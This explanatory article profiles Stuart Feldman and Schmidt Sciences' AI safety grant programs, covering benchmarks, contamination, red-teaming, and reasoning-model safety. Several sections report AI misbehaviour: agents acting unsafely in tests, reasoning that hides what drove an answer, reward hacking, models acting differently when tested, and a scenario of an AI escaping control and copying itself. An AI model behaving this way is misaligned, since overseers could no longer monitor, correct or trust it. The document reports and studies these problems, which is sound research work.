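# Stuart Feldman on Schmidt Sciences' programs in AI and AI safety science

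## Feldman's career and his case for AI in science, to 2023

Stuart (Stu) Feldman is an American computer scientist and the president of Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that funds research. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded it in 2024. Programmers know Feldman for Make, a tool for building software that he wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s. As a funder, he has argued since at least 2019 that artificial intelligence (AI) can change how scientists plan and run experiments. Schmidt Sciences funds such work and also runs a grant program on AI safety.

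AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers systems that fail in conditions their developers did not foresee, systems that people use to cause harm, and systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as well as the testing and supervision needed to catch these problems. Much of the current work concerns large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can write text and code and, when connected to other software, take actions. Researchers often compare LLMs on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks (several hundred mathematics problems, say) with a rule for scoring the answers.

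Funders shape a field like this largely through requests for proposals, public calls that set out what research they will pay for and on what terms. Schmidt Sciences depends on these calls. According to its *FAQs*, it accepts no unsolicited proposals, and a lead researcher may submit at most two proposals to any one open call in a calendar year.

### From Make to Schmidt Sciences

Feldman studied astrophysics and mathematics, earning his bachelor's degree at Princeton and his doctorate at MIT. His official biography, Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Feldman*, still puts Make ahead of his later work. At Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, he was part of the original group around the Unix operating system. He also helped write the first compiler for Fortran 77, a programming language used heavily by scientists.

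A large program consists of many source files, which a compiler translates and a further step combines. Before Make, a programmer who changed one file had to remember which other pieces depended on it, or else rebuild everything. With Make, the programmer lists once each output file, the files it depends on and the command that produces it. Make then compares the files' modification times and runs only the commands needed to update outputs that are older than their inputs, in the right order. Faces of Open Source's *Stuart Feldman* describes it as the first program to automate compilation and installation on Unix-like systems. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, gave Feldman its 2003 Software System Award for Make, with a prize of $10,000. According to the citation, printed in Communications of the ACM, nearly every large software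 system in the world had been processed by Make or one of its descendants. Feldman was the society's president from 2006 to 2008.

After Bell Labs, Feldman worked mostly in management. According to Google's list of executives, a court exhibit in Justia's *Function Media, L.L.C. v. Google, Inc. et al*, he managed research at Bellcore, another telephone research company, and then spent eleven years at IBM from mid-1995. He was founding director of IBM's Institute for Advanced Commerce, later handled internet strategy and standards, and finally set long-term science strategy as vice president for computer science in IBM Research. At Google, he was a vice president of engineering responsible for the offices in the eastern half of the Americas while Eric Schmidt was chairman and chief executive.

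Feldman later became chief scientist of Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture the Schmidts had started in 2017. He ran its Scientific Knowledge programs. US-RSE's *Schmidt Futures* (2023), a notice for a talk he gave to research software engineers that October, lists these as fellowships, early-stage research projects and larger research platforms. Schmidt Futures' unsigned *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022) also covers the venture's work outside science, including scholarships for teenagers, broadband planning tools for state governments, emergency cash for 215,000 workers and families during the pandemic, and the evacuation of more than 1,000 Afghans in 2021.

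In 2024 the Schmidts moved their science work into its own organization, Schmidt Sciences. Their launch statement says it "evolved from the core science work" of the previous five years at Schmidt Futures, and names Feldman as president and chief scientist. Legally it is a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Its five centers cover AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and science systems. Because Feldman and the science programs he led both carried over from Schmidt Futures, what he said there is a reasonable guide to the new foundation's initial ideas.

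### AI that steers the experiment

He gave the fullest early account of those ideas in 2019 to FYI, the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics. FYI was reporting on a study of automated research workflows by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Schmidt Futures was paying for the study (Thomas, 2019, *Private Funder Backs Academies Study to Spur AI-Driven Science*).

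Feldman used "AI" to mean a range of computational methods, including machine learning, pattern matching, simulation and Bayesian optimization. Scientists already applied these methods to data they had collected, and he thought anyone doing image analysis without machine learning was doing it wrong. He had taken an interest in very good scientists who, he said, were going further and using AI to "derive and guide the overall experiment plan".

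Bayesian optimization is one example. A chemist who wants a better catalyst can vary the ingredients, temperature and pressure in far more combinations than any laboratory can try. The program starts from a handful of trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the yield of every untried combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the next trial, balancing combinations with high predicted yields against those with uncertain predictions. It updates the model with the result and repeats the process. The chemist still chooses the goal and what to vary, but no longer chooses each trial.

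Feldman said that by running and analyzing thousands of experiments in quick succession, a university-sized laboratory might produce more than an industrial one using older manual methods, and might also get much better answers. He was extrapolating from examples he had seen, and Thomas reports no measurements for them.

One of the examples was the Prime Focus Spectrograph, an instrument that a group at Princeton and Johns Hopkins was working on for the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii. A spectrograph spreads light into its component colors, from which astronomers can infer what a star or galaxy contains and how it moves. This one has 2,400 optical fibers, and its operators can point each fiber at a different target for as long as they like. They therefore have to decide when to move each fiber to its next target.

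In the simplest case, the clarity of a spectrum grows with the square root of the exposure time, so four hours on one faint galaxy give a spectrum only twice as clear as one hour would. The same four hours of fiber time could go to four galaxies at the lower clarity. That would suit somebody mapping the positions of a great many galaxies, but somebody studying the chemistry of a single object may get nothing useful from one hour. The rule for assigning fibers would be simple if everyone agreed on what an observation was worth after any given time, but that agreement is hard to reach. With it, they could move fibers around until no switch of a few minutes from one target to another added to the total worth.

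An algorithm can allot 2,400 fibers faster and more consistently than a committee can, but the committee must first settle what the algorithm should maximize. Feldman framed the problem as "How do I maximize what we're learning by my choice of exposures?" He found the question philosophically intriguing and mathematically more so, because even how to formulate it was not obvious. He also expected "squabbles" among observers, each with short-term goals and a claim on the instrument.

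His other theme was record-keeping. A workflow engine is software that carries a process through its steps and documents them. Businesses use these engines for administration, and researchers use them in clinical trials, which require heavy documentation. Most other scientists had not adopted them, and Feldman did not blame them, because changing course when something interesting turns up can lead to discoveries. But electronic laboratory notebooks and open science were gaining ground, and he thought automated workflows had strong prospects because they could help with replication, in which others repeat a study to see whether its result holds. An engine can only carry out explicitly defined steps, so a second laboratory can start from the procedure itself rather than from a few paragraphs in a journal. Make works on the same principle, though Feldman does not draw the comparison in the interview.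 He noted that companies could also use these tools for proprietary research, so automation would not by itself make science open.

The two themes are in some tension because a procedure that an AI redirects after each result, unlike a fixed one, may not run the same way twice. A slightly different measurement on the second run can lead to a different next step and eventually a different experiment. Anyone trying to repeat the work would need a record of every decision and the data behind it. Feldman hoped the new approach would allow "the recording of far more metadata that will permit replication", metadata being information about how a laboratory got its results. That is probably right, but it depends on laboratories choosing to record the decisions and share them.

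Feldman had a stake in the study. His employer sponsored it, he sat on the Academies' Board on Research Data and Information, and the study committee included Tapio Schneider, a Caltech climate scientist whose work Schmidt Futures funded. Feldman told the committee to interpret its charge as it saw fit and said he valued the view of independent experts. He also said openly that he wanted the study to result in federal agencies starting to support AI-steered research. He thought existing efforts, such as the National Science Foundation's "Harnessing the Data Revolution", were still about analyzing large volumes of data.

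### Money for people, platforms and software

Schmidt Futures' general policy was to fund work first in the hope that government would follow. Feldman presented it to the same Academies board on 15 January 2020. His slides, *Schmidt Futures* (Feldman, 2020), describe a "risk transfer strategy" in which a private donor can back people and ideas that may come to nothing, and the public benefits from those that succeed. In practice, this meant looking for exceptional people with limited track records, giving them a network of peers, and being ready to revise a program once it was running.

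Each science program was based on a thesis about what was holding research back. Three postdoctoral programs and one mid-career program were meant to address the roadblocks that young scientists meet. Schmidt Futures had also seeded more than 20 early projects, on the thesis that really new work is too risky for ordinary funders. According to the slides, universities need to change to make the most of software and AI, and five of them were trying different ways of doing so. Because shared resources can have a large effect, there was also funding for petascale data storage and for a platform to annotate the Human Cell Atlas, a catalog of the cells in the body.

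The slides present the argument from the FYI interview as a program called AI-Accelerated Science, described as "using AI techniques to drive outer loop of research". The outer loop is choosing what to try next, as opposed to running and analyzing a single trial. Six projects were under way, on the telescope, new antibiotics, catalysts and nanostructures, a climate model, the development of the nervous system, and the release of government data for social science. Schmidt Futures was also reviewing 19 proposals for a virtual institute on climate modeling. The unsigned fact sheet of 2022 credits that institute with more than 75 publications and a thousandfold speedup in one kind of statistical learning in climate models.

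In January 2022, two years after Feldman's slides, Schmidt Futures (2022) announced a Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, with centers at Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington. According to the announcement, most researchers have no training in software engineering, and projects stall when scientists try to build on unstable or outdated code. The centers would hire professional engineers to write software that other groups could use and extend for years. GeekWire's *University of Washington joins $40M campaign to enlist more software engineers* reported that each center would get $2 million a year for five years. Feldman said the institute would speed up discovery by supporting longer-term platforms, encouraging good practice in open science, and giving scientists access to high-end computing, massive databases and machine learning. The link to his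 2019 argument is fairly direct, since a recorded workflow is of little use to another laboratory that cannot run the code. The institute continued under Schmidt Sciences, whose *Virtual Institute for Scientific Software* describes it in nearly the same words.

Later in 2022 Schmidt Futures committed a larger sum, $148 million, to the Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship, which trains scientists with doctorates in other fields to use AI. UChicago Data Science Institute's *New Schmidt Futures Fellowship at UChicago* describes a plan for about 160 fellows a year at nine universities, four of them in the United States, two in Britain, two in Singapore and one in Canada. Each university would choose up to 20 new fellows a year for up to six years. The fellowship applied the 2020 policy on a larger scale, using early-career people to change how universities do research.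 Oxford, one of the nine, later chose Feldman to give the program's annual lecture, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Schmidt AI in Science Annual Lecture 2026* (2026).

Chicago's announcement quotes university staff but not Feldman. One of them, the computer scientist Rebecca Willett, raised a concern about the reliability of scientific results that is absent from his statements. She said that success in computer vision and language processing did not mean scientists could use AI off the shelf, and that nobody had settled how to quantify the uncertainty in an AI system's output.

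Feldman does not mention AI risk, in the sense of harm that AI systems might do, in his 2019 interview, his 2020 slides or his 2022 statement on software. In the slides, "risk" means the chance that a grant will fail. His telescope example comes closest, because it concerns what objective to give an automated system, but he treated that as a problem of mathematics and of sharing an instrument fairly. The omission is weak evidence of his views on AI risk, because he was talking about programs for scientists, mostly to people who fund science or manage its data, and the 2022 statement came ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI he had in mind fitted models and chose the next measurement in experiments whose purpose a scientist had already set.

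## The AI safety science program begins, 2024 to February 2025

In September 2024, during its first year, Schmidt Sciences drafted an unsigned plan, *SAFE-AI* (2024), for research on the harm that AI systems themselves might do. In it, the foundation concedes that "AI safety" has no agreed definition and that no clear way has emerged "to know if an LLM is safe and trustworthy". Feldman was running the foundation, but his name does not appear in the draft, so it is evidence of what the foundation wanted to fund and only indirect evidence of what he thought.

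The foundation criticized existing safety benchmarks because their scientific basis was rarely clear and fast-improving models soon outgrew them. Once every new model scores close to full marks, a test no longer separates better models from worse ones. The foundation therefore wanted principles of test design that would still hold after current models were replaced. It was most interested in the strongest LLMs and in agents, which are LLMs connected to other software to take actions such as browsing the web or running code.

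### The draft agenda

The draft divides basic research into three themes: assurance, generalizability and automated testing.

Assurance concerns the evidence that would justify confidence in a system. If an engineer runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no failures in 300 trials only about 5% of the time. But this works only if the trials are a fair sample of later use, and people ask LLMs for things that no tester thought of. Some users also deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. The foundation asked whether statistics, theoretical computer science or metrology (the science of measurement) could supply something better.

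Researchers already have guarantees for simple properties. With certified robustness, they can prove that no sufficiently small change to an input, such as slightly altering an image's pixels, will change a classifier's answer. No number of trials could establish this, because trials can't cover every possible change. Nobody has a comparable proof for a property like "does not help users commit fraud", which is hard even to state precisely.

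The foundation also asked what makes a benchmark a good predictor of a system's later behavior, and how to set the threshold at which a measured capability should cause concern. According to the draft, developers set such thresholds "only by intuition", as in the AI company Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

A more practical problem is test-set contamination. LLM developers collect training text from a huge number of sources, and some of it may include questions that researchers later use as a test. If 20% of a benchmark has leaked into a model's training data, and the model gets 95% of the leaked questions and 60% of the others right, it will score 67% (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60), even though its score on unfamiliar questions is 60%. A rival that had seen none of the questions and scored 64% would rank lower despite being the better model. On a safety test, the contaminated model might refuse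 harmful requests that appeared in its training data but comply with new, slightly different ones.

Testers can't just drop the leaked questions, because they don't know which ones leaked. Searching the training data for exact copies misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually cannot search that data at all. It is also unclear what counts as contamination. Students learn by working through problems similar to those on an exam but cheat if they see the exam itself, and a model's training data can contain anything between the two. The foundation asked how to detect leaks of related but not identical questions, and how to design tests that measure the underlying ability.

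Generalizability is how far a result holds beyond the model that produced it. University researchers often work with small models or open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Their findings matter much less if they do not apply to the largest commercial systems or to next year's versions. The foundation asked whether scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to data on how performance changes with a model's size or training, could support confident predictions about safety.

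A proof about one agent also might not hold for several. For example, a company might let one agent read customer records but not send email, and let another send email but not read records. Neither agent could leak the records alone, but the two could do it together.

The draft expresses skepticism about relative measures, such as rankings built from many verdicts from judges on which of two models gave the safer answer. Each verdict provides only one bit of information about two very complicated systems. Another problem, which the draft doesn't mention, is that the safer of two models may still be unsafe.

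The remaining theme rests on the strong claim that generative AI systems are so large, varied and changeable that only automated testing can be adequate. This resembles Feldman's 2019 case for automated experiments, but that does not show that he wrote the theme. Automation would require test environments realistic enough to be informative and closed enough that an agent can misbehave in them without hurting anyone. It would probably also require LLMs to grade other LLMs. Graders have biases, and a developer who trains a model against a grader may produce a model that exploits the grader's mistakes. The foundation asked how to keep graders reliable under such training, and whether testing could be fully automated at all.

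Alongside this basic work, Schmidt Sciences planned to fund applied research on new evaluations. It chose problems that kept schools, hospitals and other important users from relying more on LLMs: inaccuracy, hate speech and defamation, persuasion and deception, misreading what a user wants, and breaches of privacy. The applied projects would reveal new difficulties for the basic researchers to explain.

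### What the foundation would not fund

The draft also lists five kinds of work that the foundation did not plan to support "at this point", and gives no reason for excluding two of them.

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. The foundation considered this good and important engineering, but not basic science. It called research on ethics, policy and governance hugely important, but left it to other funders and to separate grants of its own.

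The foundation gave two reasons for excluding conventional formal verification, in which researchers prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. It doubted that anyone could currently prove important safety properties of the largest LLMs this way, and ARIA, a British government agency, already planned to fund the approach through its Safeguarded AI program. The foundation made an exception for certified robustness, which it considered promising.

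The draft also excluded new methods for making models safer, such as better fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and machine unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a trained model). It gives no reason for this, stating only that some such methods were expected to emerge from the funded research anyway and would matter more in later stages of the program. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), the call that followed in April, already includes improving safety among the program's aims.

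The draft's last exclusion, which it does not explain, is catastrophic risk. The category covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity capabilities, and systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. Many people in AI safety see these dangers as the main reason the field exists. The exclusion also fits awkwardly with the draft's own example of thresholds set by intuition, Anthropic's policy, which is largely about catastrophic risks. Better methods for setting thresholds would therefore be most useful in the area the foundation had ruled out. Perhaps the foundation meant to develop the methods on ordinary failures and let others apply them to the worst ones, which would be reasonable, but the draft does not propose this.

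### The launch and Feldman's statement

On February 11, 2025, the foundation announced its first grants under the name AI Safety Science. They totaled $10 million for 27 projects, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, would provide computing power, and OpenAI would give researchers access to its API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model and receive its answers.

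In the first of his three sentences in the release, Feldman said that "addressing these gaps now is essential" if future AI systems were to be safe, trustworthy and beneficial. He probably meant three gaps listed earlier in the release's unsigned text: safety benchmarks are limited, funding falls far short of what future risks require, and university researchers lack the resources to contribute effectively. Only the first is a scientific problem; the others concern who gets to work on it and with what resources, which had been the main concern of his programs at Schmidt Futures.

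He then said the program was more than a source of funding, calling it "a movement to energize the scientific community into action." He did not explain "movement" any further, but the word fits his older policy of spending private money first in the hope that others will follow. Grants to 27 projects cannot settle whether LLMs are safe, but they might lead more scientists to take up the question. The release supports this reading, since it announces a meeting of the grantees in California later that year and further calls for proposals.

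Feldman ended by promising more than the program could deliver. He said that once the groundwork for a science of AI safety was in place, "we will be able to ensure" that AI works for people in a responsible and equitable way. Five months earlier, his foundation had written that researchers could guarantee only simple properties of AI systems. Whether AI serves people equitably also depends a good deal on who owns it, who can afford it and what the law requires. These are matters for policy research, which the draft left to other grants. Such promises are common in press releases, so this one is weak evidence of Feldman's views.

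Of the two other people quoted, Eric Schmidt described the danger that advanced AI systems "will act in ways that contradict human values and interests", which he said was not inevitable. Feldman's quoted remarks describe no comparable danger. Michael Belinsky, who led the program, talked mostly about money, saying that philanthropy, commercial AI labs and government all underfunded the science of AI safety. His background was in philanthropy consulting and development finance, and SCAI's *Michael BELINSKY* (2025), a conference biography, credits him with supporting the design of the foundation's AI programs. He also made the comment that best explains the program's choice of subjects. COINTURK FINANCE's *Eric Schmidt Funds $10 Million A.I. Safety Research Initiative*, a secondhand account on a business news site, quotes him as wanting to solve problems "of the current systems that people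 use today" rather than those of outdated models such as GPT-2.

If funding was one of the gaps, the program's $10 million did little to close it. The money averages about $370,000 a project, which fits the $500,000 maximum that COINTURK FINANCE reports. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) quotes a January 2024 article in which Eric Schmidt wrote that many LLMs cost more than $100 million to develop. The whole program cost about a tenth as much as one such model.

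$370,000 can pay for useful safety research partly because testing a model is far cheaper than building one. A small team can write a benchmark, run it on models that companies have already trained and publish useful results about all of them. Free computing and API access reduce the expenses the grants must cover. This argument is strong for the projects on benchmarks and agents but weaker for questions about how training data or model size affects safety. Answering those at the scale of commercial models means training many large models, which $370,000 will not pay for.

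The other part of the answer depends on the "movement", meaning whether more money followed. In October 2025, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published by Coefficient Giving, another philanthropic funder, still described efforts to reduce AI risks as "profoundly underfunded". But eight months was too short for a fair test, and a funder looking for partners has reason to stress the shortage.

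### The first projects

Agents are the most common subject in the first round. Of the 27 titles in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, 12 concern single agents or groups of them. Two others concern contamination. One project would use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to detect whether the model had seen a test before. The other is about what should count as contamination.

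Some of the titles seem to fall under the draft's exclusions, and a few do. The clearest case is "Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity", led by Daniel Kang at the University of Illinois. Adams quotes him as describing the work as "creating benchmarks of cybersecurity capabilities of AI agents", and the draft's list of catastrophic risks includes cybersecurity capabilities. According to COINTURK FINANCE, Kang said that an AI able to carry out cyberattacks by itself might be a first step towards one that escapes a laboratory's control and copies itself across the internet, a danger the draft also excludes.

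His Illinois colleague Bo Li planned a virtual environment with "advanced red teaming algorithms" for automatically evaluating AI systems and agents. The draft rules out developing automated red-teaming but invites work on automated testing. Her project involves both, which are hard to separate in practice because a good automated test of an agent will often include attempts to make it misbehave.

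"Formal Verification of Software" falls within the literal wording of the draft's exclusion, which covers "conventional formal verification methods" in general, but outside the main reason for it. The foundation's doubt was about proving properties of LLMs, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Ordinary software has explicit instructions, and programmers have proved properties of it for decades. Granted AI, a grant search site, lists grantees in an order that matches the project titles, which would give this project to Evan Miyazono and Alexandre Rademaker of the nonprofit Atlas Computing. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Miyazono as a grantee of the program.

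Several other projects, judging by their titles, aim to make systems safer as well as to measure them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Mila institute in Quebec, had a grant for a guardrail for the most advanced models. Other grants were for defenses against prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads) and for eliminating harmful capabilities. The September draft is therefore a poor guide to what the foundation funded five months later. The foundation had said it would revisit the list, and it may have preferred good proposals to strict boundaries.

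A paper has since been published under the name of one of these projects, OpenAgentSafety at Carnegie Mellon University. Most earlier safety tests for agents used simulated environments or unrealistic versions of tools. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) gave agents a real web browser, file system, command line, messaging platform and code execution environment. Its more than 350 tasks cover eight categories of risk. They run over several turns and can involve several users, some with harmless aims and some with hostile ones.

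The team tested seven well-known LLMs. On "safety-vulnerable" tasks, those in which the agent had an opening to do something unsafe, the rate of unsafe behavior ranged from 49% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers chose the tasks to expose problems, so these rates don't measure how often such agents act unsafely in ordinary office work. Both models are also well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. The framework may last longer, since other researchers can add tools, tasks and kinds of attack to it. If they keep doing so, it partly meets the foundation's demand for tests that do not go out of date.

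Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*, had a grant for "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents". In engineering, five nines means working 99.999% of the time, or failing once in 100,000 attempts. By the same reasoning as in the 300-trial example, an engineer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent was that reliable, so a benchmark of a few hundred tasks is far too small to show this.

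*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper with Princeton funding that also credits Schmidt Sciences, probably comes from this project. Among other things, its researchers measured outcome consistency, which is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. An average score doesn't show this. If two agents both score 70% on ten tasks, one might always solve the same seven, while the other solves each of the ten on 70% of its attempts. A user who learns which seven tasks the first agent can do can rely on it for those, but the second has only a 17% chance of solving any given task five times in a row (0.7⁵). The researchers present their account of reliability as a working basis for measurement, not a formal definition. They corrected their calculation of outcome consistency after readers found a mistake in an earlier version.

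The most delicate grant went to Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department and sits on OpenAI's board. He planned to study adversarial transfer, in which an attack developed on one model also works on others. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, his 2023 research showed how to get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. If attackers can perfect a method on a free model and use it on a commercial one, a company gains little protection from keeping its model's internals secret. Explaining why attacks transfer would help every developer, including OpenAI.

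The program relies on OpenAI for access to models it tests and also funds a member of OpenAI's board, which invites doubts about its independence. OpenAI decides which models to offer and on what terms, and it could end the arrangement. An API also shows researchers only a model's answers, so a team that wants to look inside a model for signs of contamination must use an open-weight one and hope that its findings apply to closed models. Bo Li's project examines how much access to a model different kinds of evaluation need. Schmidt Sciences had other ties to AI developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names it as a philanthropic partner in a separate fund backed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. An undated copy of the program's page on Granted AI lists a member of OpenAI's technical staff among the program's advisers.

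Some of these objections have good answers. Researchers cannot test the most widely used models without access to them, and Kolter was attacking ChatGPT's safeguards well before he took a grant from this program. The results so far do not seem to favor OpenAI either, since its o3-mini had the highest rate of unsafe behavior in *OpenAgentSafety*. But one unflattering result is weak evidence about studies that researchers never proposed because they lacked access. The foundation could have answered part of the objection by publishing its conflict-of-interest rules alongside the awards. The launch release includes no such rules, and it presents Kolter's seat on the board as a credential.

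## Grants on reasoning models and a joint alignment fund, March to December 2025

On March 13, 2025, a month after announcing its first safety grants, Schmidt Sciences opened a second call, entirely about reasoning models. These are LLMs that work through a problem at length before they answer. Early examples were OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Until then, developers had improved LLMs mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Reasoning models also use more computing power while answering, called inference-time compute. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the behavior that earned high scores. The models learn to break a problem into steps, check intermediate results and try another approach when one fails. A user can then get a better answer to a hard question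 by letting the model run longer.

Schmidt Sciences expected this to produce both "novel failure modes" and "novel opportunities for safeguards". A model that writes thousands of words before answering has more chances to go wrong, and those words may reveal something dangerous even if the final answer is harmless. But a supervisor can also read what the model wrote before it answered.

### The terms of the call

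Applicants had 500 words to name the most critical technical safety challenge or opportunity that inference-time compute had created and explain how they would address it. The foundation then invited some of them to write full proposals. It offered up to $500,000 per project for 12 to 18 months, and allowed at most 10% for indirect costs, such as university overheads. Grantees would get the same free computing power and access to OpenAI's models as in the first round.

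The 2024 draft set out research themes in detail, but this call let applicants choose the problem. It also dropped or loosened several of the draft's exclusions. The foundation now invited methods for making models safer, and it excluded research on catastrophic risk and conventional formal verification only if the work had nothing to do with inference-time compute. A team studying whether longer reasoning makes a model more helpful to someone building a chemical weapon could therefore apply. The foundation still excluded policy research and most testing that relied on human red-teamers.

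### Can supervisors trust the written reasoning?

The foundation gave chain-of-thought faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer, as one example of a good topic. Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a planted hint, such as a note that a professor favors answer C. The model switches to the hinted answer on 100 questions. Some models' answers vary from run to run, so the researcher also repeats the questions without the hint to make sure the switches are not chance. The written reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of the 100 cases and gives only other reasons for the answer in the remaining 70.

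On this test the model's reasoning is faithful 30% of the time, so someone relying on it would miss the real cause of the answer in the other 70% of cases. That may not matter much when the influence is a professor's opinion, but it could also be an attacker's hidden instruction or a flaw in the grading software that the model has learned to exploit. The 30% applies only to this kind of hint, and a model might disclose other influences more or less often.

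Researchers can also test faithfulness without a hint. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests from earlier work. A researcher can ask for the answer with no reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces the reasoning, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it. Results from inserted mistakes are harder to interpret, because a model that keeps its answer may have either not used the reasoning or corrected the mistake.

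The foundation also asked whether more faithful reasoning makes systems safer in practice. Supervisors may not need complete faithfulness, since they can catch an agent planning to delete files it should not touch if the plan appears in the text, even without a full account of what influenced it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a July position paper endorsed by the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring alongside existing safety methods. It also warned that the ability to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

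OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* is fairly encouraging. In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final answers. Models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. OpenAI sells reasoning models, so it has an interest in this result. It also found that a developer can often get the same ability from a smaller model that thinks for longer and is easier to monitor, but must pay for more computing, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

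### The twenty projects

Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects on inference-time compute by title only. If every grant stayed within the limit, the projects cost at most $10 million in total, about as much as the first round.

Six of the titles concern whether people can read and trust a model's reasoning. One project would check whether models' stated reasoning is faithful by having them run and debug code, where the stated steps can be compared with what the program did. Another is about latent reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps in its internal numbers instead of in words, so a supervisor can't read them. One team asks whether chain-of-thought monitoring will significantly improve safety. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon have a grant to make models' explanations reflect how they reached their answers, according to Stanford's *Vasilis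 Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when and why LLMs show motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing toward a conclusion one already favors (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026).

Five more projects study what could go wrong and whether tests would reveal it. They cover the new risks and basic limits of inference-time compute, agents that pursue goals learned through reinforcement learning, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. One would use "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a flaw in order to study it.

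The other nine, nearly half, are mainly attempts to make models safer while they reason. They include work on robots, on preventing overconfidence in models, and on steering a model away from bad outcomes as it generates text. The change in scope therefore greatly affected what the foundation funded.

### Early results

The round's clearest published result concerns conflicting instructions. A company that builds a product on an LLM usually puts standing rules in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's request. If the two conflict, the model should follow the system prompt, but it often does not, and attackers exploit this. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to work out which instruction takes priority before answering. They acknowledge support from Schmidt Sciences.

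The team started with 7,192 exercises in which the system prompt sets a rule that a simple program can check, such as using no capital letters. For half of them, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the user's request to conflict with the rule. Training on these exercises, none of which concerned safety, rewarded a model for following the system prompt.

Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 46% to 63% on a benchmark of conflicting instructions. The 46% was achieved with a written reminder to think about which instruction takes priority. The researchers then put safety rules in the system prompt and tried harmful requests designed to get around them. These succeeded 41% of the time after training, down from 64%, while the model still went along with 98% of harmless requests.

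To test whether the reasoning mattered, the team also trained a version of the model without it. That version scored only 45% on conflicting instructions and complied with only 78% of harmless requests. This comparison is better evidence that the reasoning mattered than the reasoning text alone, because a model could write about priorities at length without that affecting its answer. Forcing the model trained with reasoning to continue past its normal stopping point did not significantly improve its score.

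A 41% success rate for attackers is still high, and the benefits varied between models. On the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the reminder alone raised the score on conflicting instructions from 71% to 91%, and training added less than two points. Training helped that model more against harmful requests, which succeeded 24% of the time, down from 38%. But after training, one type of prompt injection against Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning succeeded 58% of the time, up from 40%. Companies could probably use the method alongside other safeguards, but not on its own.

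Other teams have studied questions that the foundation also funded, such as reward hacking, though their papers are not necessarily results of its grants. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. This can happen without further training, for example in best-of-N, a method in which a model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 200 is bad but mistakenly gets the top score. The chance of at least one such answer is about 2% with four answers and about 92% with 500, so generating more answers makes a bad choice much more likely.

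*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of such methods, real quality must first rise and then fall as the system relies more on an imperfect scorer. It proposes to "hedge" by trusting very high scores less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its alternative method, which treats scores more pessimistically, kept improving as the number of answers grew.

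Removing dangerous knowledge from a reasoning model is hard because the model may leave it out of its answer but still write it in its reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that, after unlearning, the reasoning still leaked sensitive content in 19.7% of the samples on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. According to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, Sijia Liu of Michigan State, Atlas Wang of Texas and Huan Zhang of Illinois have a grant to remove such content from both the reasoning and the answer. *REDaCT* (2026) sets the same goal and adds that the model should perform as well as before on everything else.

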